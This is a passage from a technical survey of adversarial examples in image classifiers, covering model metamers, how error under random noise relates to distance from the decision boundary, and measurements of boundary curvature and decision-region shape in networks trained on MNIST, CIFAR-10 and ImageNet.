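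The linear example raises the possibility that the static is left over from the start of the search. Feather and colleagues tried other search procedures, and people still recognised the metamers poorly. Favouring smooth images in the search helped somewhat. Adversarial training of the network helped more, and because the search was the same, the network's own responses must account for much of the difference. Training with random perturbations of equal size did not have this benefit. People still recognised late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than natural images.

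Other networks also generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of various image networks, the metamers that other networks recognised best were also the ones people recognised best. Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore specific to that network rather than required by the task.

Common robustness tests did not detect this difference. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted worst-case perturbations equally well, but people recognised one version's metamers much more easily. Across 26 image networks, accuracy on corrupted photographs did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the metamers. Robustness tests alter an image in ways that leave the object recognisable to people, then check whether the network's label changes. Metamers keep the network's response the same, and people are tested on whether they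 still see the object.

A model can pass the metamer test without being a good model of vision. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamers would be near-copies of the original. Researchers also cannot construct human metamers in the same way, because they cannot read out a person's internal responses in enough detail. *MAME*, a method published in 2026, instead uses feedback from human observers to explore metamers.

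## Error under random noise and distance to the decision boundary

The shortest perturbation that changes a classifier's label is usually far shorter than random noise that has the same effect. Much of this gap follows from high-dimensional geometry, which also makes it possible to estimate an image's distance from the decision boundary using the error rate on noisy copies of the image.

### A flat boundary

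Take a linear classifier with two classes, and let $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$ be the difference between their logits. The decision boundary is the flat surface where $g(x) = 0$. An image $x_0$ reaches it soonest by moving along $w$ or directly against it, so the boundary distance is

$$r = \frac{|g(x_0)|}{\|w\|}.$$

If the image moves along some other unit vector $v$, only the part of the movement along $w$ brings it closer to the boundary. It then has to travel

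$$|t| = \frac{r}{|\cos\theta|},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $w$. A random $v$ favours none of the $d$ dimensions, so $\cos^2\theta$ has an average of $1/d$. The cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, and the boundary is typically about $\sqrt d$ times farther away than at its nearest point.

In high dimensions, $\sqrt d\,\cos\theta$ is approximately standard Gaussian, with a median absolute value of 0.67, so the median distance is $1.48\sqrt d\,r$. This is 82 times $r$ for a CIFAR-10 image and 575 times $r$ for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values. These distances include crossings on either side of the image. If the image moves in only one direction, it moves away from the boundary half the time and never reaches it.

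### Random subspaces and curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied perturbations that are partly random and partly worst-case. They drew a random subspace with $m$ dimensions and looked for the shortest perturbation within it that changes the label. With $m = 1$ this is a random direction, and with $m = d$ it is an ordinary worst-case perturbation. A random subspace typically captures a share $m/d$ of the squared length of $w$, so the distance to a flat boundary within it is about

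$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r.$$

An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one, however many pixels the image has. For two classes and $m = 250$, the theorem implies that the required length is between 0.90 and 1.13 times the estimate with a probability of at least 70%. For a single random direction, the range is 0.3 to 33 times the estimate, because the direction may be almost parallel to the boundary.

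To extend the result to curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the boundary between two classes. At each point, they took the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays within one class's region. The curvature $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls, over all points and both sides. A flat boundary has curvature 0, and a sphere of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$.

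A curved surface departs from its tangent plane by about $\tfrac12\kappa t^2$ at a distance $t$ from the point of contact. With $t = \sqrt{d/m}\,r$, the departure is small compared with $r$ only if $\kappa r$ is small compared with $m/d$. The theorem accordingly requires

$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

where $\zeta$ is a constant close to 1 for large $m$ and much larger for small $m$. Under this condition, curvature lowers the guaranteed range by at most 12.5% at the bottom and raises it by at most 45% at the top.

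For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the condition requires the tightest bend in the boundary to have a radius of at least 500 times $r$. For a single random direction and a CIFAR-10 image, the radius must exceed 15,000 times $r$. The theorem also assumes a smooth boundary, but a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, where this kind of curvature is infinite. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the estimate holds for such networks.

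Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 images each, with a new random subspace for every image. In subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the measured distance to the decision boundary averaged 1.05 times the estimate for a small network on MNIST, 1.10 times for one on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 times for two ImageNet networks. These subspaces had about 8 dimensions for MNIST, 31 for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for ImageNet, so the averages do not cover purely random noise, which is the one-dimensional case.

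The estimate can also be useful for subspaces that are not random. In one demonstration, the perturbation had to be a combination of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. A combination too faint to see made a network label the image "pineapple".

### Estimating the nearest error from noise

Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The part of the noise along $w$ is a single Gaussian value with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the number of pixels. The classifier errs when this part points towards the boundary and exceeds $r$. The noise error rate for the image is therefore

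$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this half-space formula to ask whether worst-case perturbations are surprisingly small. If a classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$ and the nearest error should be 0.23 units away. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise itself has a length of about 5.5, which is 24 times as far.

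The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. At the same noise strength, an error rate of one in a million still implies an error 0.48 units away.

The formula applies to one image at a time, so it can mislead when $\mu$ is an average over a test set. An average of 1% could mean that every image has a noise error rate of 1%, or that the classifier always mislabels one image in a hundred and the rest are far from any boundary.

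*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the analysis to noise that is correlated between pixels. For a flat boundary, the relevant $\sigma$ is then the standard deviation of the noise along $w$. Correlated noise can cause more errors than independent noise of the same length if it varies mostly in directions that affect the classifier's output.

Ford and colleagues compared the formula with five networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise strength that gave a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error by repeatedly following the gradient. Most results were close to the formula's prediction, but each plotted point was the median of 50 images, which hides some of the variation between them. The table shows three individual images.

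| Image | Noise $\sigma$ | Share mislabelled | Predicted distance | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mislabelled "frog" | 0.04 | 2.1% | 0.081 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10, another image | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet panda, mislabelled "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.246 | 0.189 |

The paper prints an error rate of 0.21% for the first image, but the predicted distance fits 2.1%. A distance larger than predicted may only mean that the search missed the nearest error, but a smaller one, as for the panda, means that the boundary is not flat. When any wrong label was allowed, the search found an error labeled "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 units from the panda. A flat boundary that close would put 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side.

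The second CIFAR-10 image gives more direct evidence that errors from random noise and worst-case errors lie in the same region. The noise had a typical length of 2.8, but the average of many mislabelled noisy copies was only 0.33 units from the clean image, and the network mislabelled that average too. Averaging cancelled most of the noise and left a component that pointed towards the boundary. Researchers use the same kind of averaging to recover a template from static.

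### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The half-space formula is exact only for a flat boundary. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for any classifier. Let $E$ be the set of all inputs that the classifier mislabels, and suppose that a share $\mu < \tfrac12$ of the noisy copies of an image falls in $E$. Then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point of $E$ is at most

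$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The bound is exact when $E$ is a half-space, which is all points on one side of a flat boundary. Any other set with the same error rate under noise is at least as close to the typical noisy copy. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\mu = 1\%$, at least half of all noisy copies are within 0.23 units of an error.

However, the theorem does not limit the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. A classifier could label every point within 5.71 units of a CIFAR-10 image correctly and every point beyond that incorrectly. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has an average length of 5.54, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so about 1% of noisy copies would be misclassified. The median noisy copy would be 0.17 units from an error, as the theorem allows, but the clean image would be 5.71 units from one. Conversely, a tiny pocket of errors right beside the clean image would make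 its distance to the boundary almost zero, yet random noise would practically never land in that pocket.

Ford and colleagues also searched for errors near 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. In all five networks, the median distance from a noisy copy to an error was close to the largest the theorem permits. Moving the errors much farther from noisy images would therefore require a lower noise error rate.

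### How training changes both measures

If adversarial errors and errors under random noise share a boundary, training against one should help with the other. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on noisy images both increased the average distance to the boundary and the noise strength needed for a 1% error rate. Adversarial training increased the distance more, while noise training increased the tolerated noise more. The adversarially trained network departed most from the half-space formula, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicted.

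Training with noise did not improve accuracy on every type of distortion. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of distorted CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over five strengths of each distortion. The noise used in training had standard deviations up to 0.1.

| Distortion | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
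| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average over all distortions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

The losses may occur because both methods teach a network to ignore faint variation, and fog and low contrast make the whole image faint.

The link between error under random noise and distance to the decision boundary clearly does not hold for one MNIST network. Adversarial training had made it resistant to small changes in each pixel, but under noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes small changes, but large noise pushes many pixels past the threshold, where rounding makes the change bigger. The network's response is then far from linear, so the half-space formula fails.

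Training on noisy images does not eliminate errors on noisy images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with added noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### One problem or two?

Ford and colleagues conclude that researchers who study worst-case perturbations and those who study random corruption are working on essentially the same problem. They recommend that anyone proposing a defence against worst-case perturbations also report accuracy under noise, which is much easier to measure. Several published defences had made the gradient useless to an attacker's search without moving the boundary, and none of the ones Ford and colleagues tested improved accuracy under noise.

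Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, emphasise the difference instead. They consider noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around an image whose distance from a flat boundary is $r$. The probability that the noise changes the label is at most

$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

If noisy versions of a CIFAR-10 image are drawn at random from a ball ten times as wide as the image's distance to the decision boundary, the chance that any one of them crosses the boundary is about one in ten million. Testing with random noise would therefore almost certainly miss the nearby boundary.

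They also describe a simple data set in which nearly every point has this problem. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, the centres are $2\epsilon$ apart, and a flat boundary runs midway between them. In many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any given plane through its centre, so almost every point is about $\epsilon$ from the boundary. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 3,072 dimensions, their bounds give the following results:

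- The classifier mislabels at most about one clean point in ten million.
- A perturbation of length 0.2 can change the label of virtually every point.
- A random perturbation of length up to 0.5 changes the label at most 0.11% of the time.

Random tests fail to reveal the weakness only if there is a gap between the classes, though a small fixed gap is enough. In a variant where the classes touch along a flat face, the distance from a typical point to the boundary shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ as the dimension $d$ grows. The component of the noise towards the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so random errors remain common however large $d$ is.

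Sutton and colleagues searched for a worst-case perturbation of each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations that were 2, 5 or 10 times as long. The last three columns of the table give the share of vulnerable test images for which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations changed the label. For the first three collections, the networks distinguished pairs of classes, and the figures are medians over several pairs.

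| Images | Worst-case perturbation found | Noise 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

These results are compatible with the half-space formula because the two groups studied different noise strengths. If the noise is $k$ times as long as the distance to the boundary, the formula gives an error rate of $\Phi(-\sqrt d / k)$.

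| Images | Error rate when noise is 10 times as long | Noise length for a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.26% | 12 times the boundary distance |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0000015% | 24 times |
| ImageNet | less than $10^{-300}$ | 167 times |

The real networks made more errors under random noise than they would with a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, a flat boundary implies that 2,000 random perturbations of each image, at ten times the boundary distance, should change the label of about 0.003% of images, but they changed the label of 40.6%. The most likely reason is that the search followed a single gradient direction and so overestimated the boundary distance. For one picture of a cat, the search found an error 1.94 units away, and 4.15% of the random perturbations, each about 19.4 units long, changed the label. The half-space formula gives a boundary distance of only 0.61 from those figures.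 For a picture of an aeroplane, the search found an error 0.39 units away, and the formula gives 0.20. A boundary that curves towards the image could also explain the extra errors.

Researchers disagree more sharply about training on noise. Sutton and colleagues trained networks on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with uniform noise of up to 0.1 or 0.5 added to each pixel value. The table averages their test results over the nine pairs.

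| Training noise per pixel | Accuracy | Worst-case perturbation found | Average length of that perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| Up to 0.1 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| Up to 0.5 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |

Noise training did not help here, whereas Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit. The third column could hardly have shown an improvement, because the search allowed perturbations up to 5 units long, and doubling a boundary distance from 0.5 to 1 would not change the result. The lengths in the last column are harder to explain. Noise training may make a network's gradient point more accurately toward the nearest error. If so, a search along one gradient direction would overestimate distances most for networks trained without noise. Ford and colleagues' repeated search is less prone to this overestimate, so their result is more reliable.

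Near a flat boundary, noise error and boundary distance determine each other, so the geometry supports treating them as one problem. However, testing with random noise can establish only a limited distance. If a classifier correctly labels all 2,000 noisy copies of an input at $\sigma = 0.1$, its true error rate at that noise level is probably below 0.15%. Even with a flat boundary, this error rate establishes a boundary distance of only about 0.3.

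Adding noise on purpose can guarantee that small perturbations will not change the output. A program labels many copies of each input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most common label. With two classes, if a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies receives the winning label, no perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 99\%$, this distance is 0.23. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) derives a similar guarantee for several classes, which improves as the gap between the two most common labels widens. The original classifier has no such guarantee, and its boundary may still pass very close to the clean image.

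### The number of pixels

The $\sqrt d$ relation compares two distances for the same image, but does not determine how the boundary distance changes with resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by training 192 networks on the same pictures at four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. The pictures showed vegetable seeds, dishes of food, or scenes made by ten image generators, which the networks had to tell apart.

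Larger images were easier to attack, as measured by the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to alter the labels of 90% of the correctly classified images. For the most robust network at each size, this change fell about 6-fold on food images and more than 20-fold on generated images as the resolution rose.

The total length of the perturbation, however, rose with resolution because the larger images have 39 times as many values. It went from about 2.0 to 5.2 units on food images and from about 0.9 to 1.2 on generated images. If the boundaries are roughly flat, the half-space formula predicts that these networks would tolerate slightly stronger random noise per pixel at high resolution, even though they tolerate much weaker worst-case changes per pixel. The study did not test random noise.

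Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also examined proofs that worst-case perturbations of clean images are unavoidable in high dimensions. These proofs assume that each class spreads fairly evenly through the input space. They estimated the volume that real classes occupy and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows, so the proofs give no useful bound. The isoperimetric result for noisy copies does not have this problem because the experimenter chooses the noise distribution. It is still not known whether the trend with resolution comes from the geometry of images or from the design of the networks.

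### Robustness curves

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) propose a robustness measure that needs only a network's outputs. They add Gaussian noise to a test set many times and record the Brier score each time, which is the average squared difference between the output probabilities and the correct label. Their measure is the 95th percentile of these scores. Plotting it against noise strength gives a robustness curve.

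On MNIST, the curve was almost flat at first, then rose steeply and began to level off. The score reached twice its noise-free value when the noise was about 0.15 times each pixel's own standard deviation, and rose fastest when the noise was about 0.40 times that standard deviation. Levene and Harris describe the curves with a four-parameter growth formula and do not relate them to boundary distance, but a flat boundary would also produce a slow start. For an image at distance $r$ from such a boundary, the error rate is 0.00003% at $\sigma = r/5$, 2.3% at $\sigma = r/2$ and 16% at $\sigma = r$.

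Scaling the noise to each pixel's standard deviation limits what the curve can detect, because a pixel that is black in every image receives no noise. Weights attached to such pixels may still hold their random starting values, and this test would not reveal it.

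## Measurements of decision boundaries around test images

The half-space formula assumes that the decision boundary near an image is flat. Researchers can check this by moving away from the image in many directions, recording where the predicted label changes, and measuring how the boundary curves there. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, by Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, is the most detailed study of this kind and examines the boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 test images.

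### Directions in which the boundary is close

Paiton and colleagues begin by searching for the shortest change to an image that alters its label. They then search for the shortest such change at right angles to the one already found, and continue in this way, always at right angles to every earlier direction. For the $m$-th direction, an optimiser minimises

$$\frac{1}{\ell\big(f(x+\delta_m),\,y\big)} + c\,\|\delta_m\|,$$

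on condition that the network mislabels $x + \delta_m$ and that all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The fraction shrinks as the loss on the correct label $y$ grows, and the other term favours short changes. The optimiser can miss the nearest error, so each length is an upper limit on the true distance.

The directions found for an image span a subspace. To explore the subspace between these directions, the researchers drew 100 random directions inside it and located the boundary along each by binary search. They repeatedly tested the midpoint between a correctly labelled point and a mislabelled one, keeping the half in which the label changed.

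The experiments used two residual networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. The images included ten from each class, all correctly labelled, and the search found 50 directions for each image. The table, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures for ResNet-50, shows how many images out of 100 change label within a given length along a given direction.

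| Training | Length | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

A single flat boundary could not produce the results for ordinary training. If the boundary distance is $r$ and the distances along perpendicular directions are $t_1, \dots, t_m$, then $r/t_i$ is the cosine of the angle between direction $i$ and the shortest path to the boundary. The squares of these cosines add up to at most 1:

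$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{r^2}{t_i^2} \le 1.$$

Among ten perpendicular directions, the distance to the boundary along at least one must therefore be at least $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times $r$. A typical image here has a boundary distance slightly above 0.1, so one of the ten distances should exceed 0.3, yet the tenth was below 0.25 for 89 images. However, an image has nine rival classes, each with its own boundary, so the sum can be as large as 9. Nearby boundaries in ten directions therefore do not prove that any boundary is curved.

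In random directions between the chosen ones, the boundary distance grew smoothly with the number of dimensions, mostly over the first few. Paiton and colleagues conclude that errors near an image are not isolated pockets or narrow spikes. Their average distances are probably too low, though, because they left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. This excluded up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. On MNIST, where most pixels are at or near black or white, it excluded about 90% in six-dimensional subspaces of the ordinary network.

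### How the boundary bends

Let $F = f_i - f_j$ be the logit of the correct class minus that of a rival, so that the boundary between them is the surface $F = 0$. At a point on this surface, take a direction $v$ of length 1 that runs along it. The curvature in that direction is

$$\kappa(v) = -\frac{v^{\top} H v}{\|\nabla F\|},$$

where $\nabla F$ is the gradient of $F$ and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Positive curvature means that the boundary bends around the image, like a bowl, and negative curvature means that it bends away. The principal curvatures are the values in $d-1$ perpendicular directions, chosen so that they include the largest and smallest curvatures. This formula is no use for the flat pieces and corners of a ReLU network's boundary, so Paiton and colleagues trained networks with a smooth activation function instead.

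The curvature measurements covered 50 images, using the first ten directions for each. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary was more curved near a test image than at points midway between test images of different classes, and more curved within the chosen subspaces than within random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially near the images. In ordinary networks, the average curvature near an image tended to be negative.

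Even a faint average curvature can greatly change the error rate under random noise, because noise moves an image in all directions at once. Suppose that the curvature stays constant over the length of the noise, with an average of $\bar\kappa$. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ then brings the boundary closer by about $\tfrac12\sigma^2(d-1)\bar\kappa$, and the error rate becomes roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma(d-1)\bar\kappa}{2}\right).$$

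For a CIFAR-10 image with $r = \sigma = 0.1$, the error rate is 16% if the boundary is flat but only 0.6% if its average curvature $\bar\kappa$ is $-0.01$. A sphere with that curvature has a radius of 100 units, almost twice the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. Such curvature could explain why the ImageNet panda had so few errors under noise despite having an error only 0.024 units away. Ford and colleagues found the half-space formula roughly accurate for most images, so the average curvature near those images must be closer to zero.

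### Training method, architecture and seed

According to Paiton and colleagues, the training method affected boundary distance and curvature far more than architecture or test accuracy did. The two networks with ordinary training had similar boundary distances. Both adversarially trained networks had much larger distances, and the WideResNet's were larger than the ResNet-50's.

The comparison covers only two architectures, both residual networks, and four networks are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from other differences. The curvature check on the WideResNet covered ten images and eight directions. Each CIFAR-10 network used only one seed. Paiton and colleagues considered this sufficient because five seeds gave similar results on MNIST, but in other work certified robustness on MNIST has varied widely between seeds.

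The evidence is also weaker for neighbouring classes. For each original class, Paiton and colleagues calculated the entropy of the wrong labels found along the 50 directions. This entropy is higher when more classes occur and when their shares are more equal. Adversarial training raised the average over the ten classes from 1.52 to 1.70 for the ResNet-50. If the paper uses natural logarithms, this is like going from 4.6 equally common classes to 5.5. For the WideResNet, the average rose only from 1.59 to 1.66, no more than the difference between the two ordinary networks. Paiton and colleagues suggest that after adversarial training, which classes are nearby depends less on similarity of meaning.

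### Why a two-dimensional picture can mislead

Many papers illustrate decision regions by colouring a plane through an image according to the predicted label. Different planes through the same image can give accurate pictures that show very different distances to the boundary. If two random directions define the plane, a flat boundary typically appears about $\sqrt{3072/2} \approx 39$ times farther from the image than its nearest point, for the same geometric reason that random noise is inefficient at reaching the boundary. With a boundary distance of 0.1, the picture shows the image almost 4 units from any other class, whereas a plane that contains the shortest path to the boundary shows it 0.1 units away.

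Computing the slice exactly does not solve this problem. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) finds the boundary of a piecewise affine network in a plane without sampling. It divides the plane one layer at a time into cells, along the lines where units switch on or off, then finds the line segment where the boundary crosses each cell.

The method is practical because $n$ lines divide a plane into at most about $n^2$ cells. In $k$ dimensions, the number of cells can grow like $n^k$, which rules out an exact map of Paiton and colleagues' 50-dimensional subspaces. They instead draw planes through one chosen direction and the most distant boundary point found by sampling. In most of these planes, the distance to the boundary changes smoothly, but in a few the boundary is much farther away between the chosen directions.

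### Connected regions with mostly flat boundaries

If a boundary lies close to every image, each class might occupy many small, separate regions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tested this on CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. They took two images with the same predicted label and checked points along the straight line between them. If any point had a different label, they moved the line's midpoint to the nearest point with the original label, then repeated the check on the lines joining that point to each image.

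They found a path for all 1,000 pairs of test images, and for every pair in which one image was a random image or a photograph of something else that had been perturbed into the class. About 80% of straight lines between two test images stayed in the region, but averages of five or more images usually fell outside it. The regions therefore appear to be connected but not convex.

*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar result for ships. Paths inside the "ship" region joined every pair of correctly labelled test images. The paper calls the region star-shaped, but that would require a single point with a straight line inside the region to every other point, and some of the paths needed several straight segments.

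A connected decision region can still have holes. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, joined four images of one class in a loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface inside the region. They filled all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet networks, checking points down to a spacing of about half a grey level per pixel. They filled all 2,000 loops in trained CIFAR-100 networks but only 877 of 1,520 in adjusted untrained networks, so training appears to simplify the regions. When tested on a region with a known hole, the procedure correctly failed to fill loops around the hole if it was large enough to detect.

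These results are less surprising if a small perturbation can give almost any image almost any label, because a small correction can then bring a path or surface back whenever it leaves its class. Swaminathan and Akgün also allowed pixel values outside the valid range, so some of their surfaces may pass through inputs that are not images. Connectedness is therefore consistent with a boundary that is close to every image, and connectedness gives little protection against noise.

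Fawzi and colleagues also measured the decision boundary's curvature near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two small networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions but strongly curved in a few, which recurred across images. They collected 200 of these shared directions, about 6.5% of the number of input dimensions. Noise confined to these directions changed labels much more often than noise of the same length at right angles to them. About 41% of the squared length of worst-case perturbations lay in these directions for one network and 36% for the other.

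Their curvatures were negative more often than positive, as in the later study. Paiton and colleagues argue that formulas in several earlier papers are wrong because they give incorrect values for a sphere. One of these formulas returns the correct curvatures plus one extra zero, which makes little difference in 3,072 dimensions. The formula printed by Fawzi and colleagues also omits a scaling of the gradient. If their program omitted it too, the curvature sizes they reported are unreliable.

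The two studies' findings may be compatible, even though they seem to disagree about whether the sensitive directions are few or many. Fifty directions are only 1.6% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so a subspace can contain many errors and still be a small part of the input space.

### Boundary volume

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measured how much boundary a region of input space contains. The boundary has $d-1$ dimensions, so its volume is the equivalent of a surface area. They sampled random points in the region and counted how many were within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the boundary. For a region of volume $V$ that contains boundary of volume $A$, this share is about

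$$\frac{2\epsilon A}{V},$$

provided that $\epsilon$ is small compared with the boundary's bends. A quick gradient-based attack decides whether each point is close enough. The error of such a sample depends on the number of points, 100,000 here, and not on the number of dimensions.

They proposed taking measurements around the training images, around boundary points between images of different classes, and throughout the space of possible images. They trained ten networks at each of several rates of dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random units during training. In convolutional networks, the volume around the training images was lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, while the volume between classes generally rose with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern.

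Burfitt and colleagues omitted the results for the whole input space because they were too noisy. The attack also works poorly far from the training data, where gradients can be too small to compute. The method therefore gives no usable estimate for static or other very unfamiliar inputs.

Sampling around a training image amounts to adding uniform noise to it, up to 0.2 per pixel in most of the experiments. This noise moves an MNIST image by about 3.2 units, so the measurement describes the boundary near moderately noisy images, whereas Paiton and colleagues start from clean ones.

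Burfitt and colleagues conclude that smoother boundaries go with better performance when the architecture suits the data. Adversarial training is a counterexample. It flattened the ResNet-50's boundary and moved it away from the images but lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8%, so performance evidently depends on how the boundary became smoother.

### Does the boundary follow the data?

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that the directions in which the boundary is close are also those in which the data do not vary. None of the measurements above shows whether this is true. In their model, natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved sheet with far fewer dimensions than the input space. According to the model, training first pulls the decision boundary close to this sheet, then makes shallow dimples in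 the boundary so that it passes below the images of one class and above those of the other.

Shamir and colleagues illustrated their model by placing clusters of two classes in a chessboard pattern on a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space. A network could separate the clusters with vertical walls, but the trained boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, with gentle dimples at the clusters, so every example was only a short vertical distance from the other class. The model explains why worst-case perturbations are short and why they look like noise instead of like the other class. It also predicts that adversarial training deepens the dimples, which fits the larger boundary distances that Paiton and colleagues measured.

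Here training makes the function steep at right angles to the data, unlike in the theory where the random starting weights remain unchanged. The sheet in the example lies at a height of 0.5, not zero, so the training loss affects the weights on the vertical coordinate.

For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. They then searched for perturbations either along the sheet or at right angles to it. Perturbations at right angles were only 1 to 3% longer than unrestricted ones, while those along the sheet were several times longer. This is their best evidence from photographs, but restricting the search to any sheet with few dimensions would lengthen the perturbations, even if the sheet had nothing to do with the data. The last column of the table gives the increase in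 length expected for a flat boundary and a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

| Images | Dimensions of the sheet | Increase in length along the sheet | Increase for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

Perturbations along the sheet were longer than this baseline only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the boundary was much closer along the sheet than in a random subspace, the opposite of what the model predicts. CIFAR-10 was also the only dataset where the unrestricted perturbations were closer to perpendicular to the sheet than random vectors would be.

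The autoencoder may also have been too inaccurate to show the direction of the sheet. Its reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 units from the originals, while the unrestricted perturbations were about 0.3 units long. The paper also gives a mean squared error that implies a distance of 0.55, which is still longer than the perturbations.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested the claim more directly in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They calculated the principal components of each CIFAR-10 class and restricted perturbations to either the 500 directions with the most variation or the 500 with the least. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% on clean images to 12% with perturbations in the first set of directions and 22% with perturbations in the second. Unrestricted perturbations of the same maximum length lowered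 it to 5%. The boundary is therefore close in both sets of directions, and slightly closer in those where the data vary most.

Xiao and colleagues also altered images through a generative model, which should keep them realistic. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 3% for an ordinary network and to 9% for an adversarially trained one, which kept 50% accuracy under ordinary worst-case perturbations. Because the changes had no size limit in pixel space, these results show that realistic-looking changes can fool a network, but not that the boundary is close to the original image.

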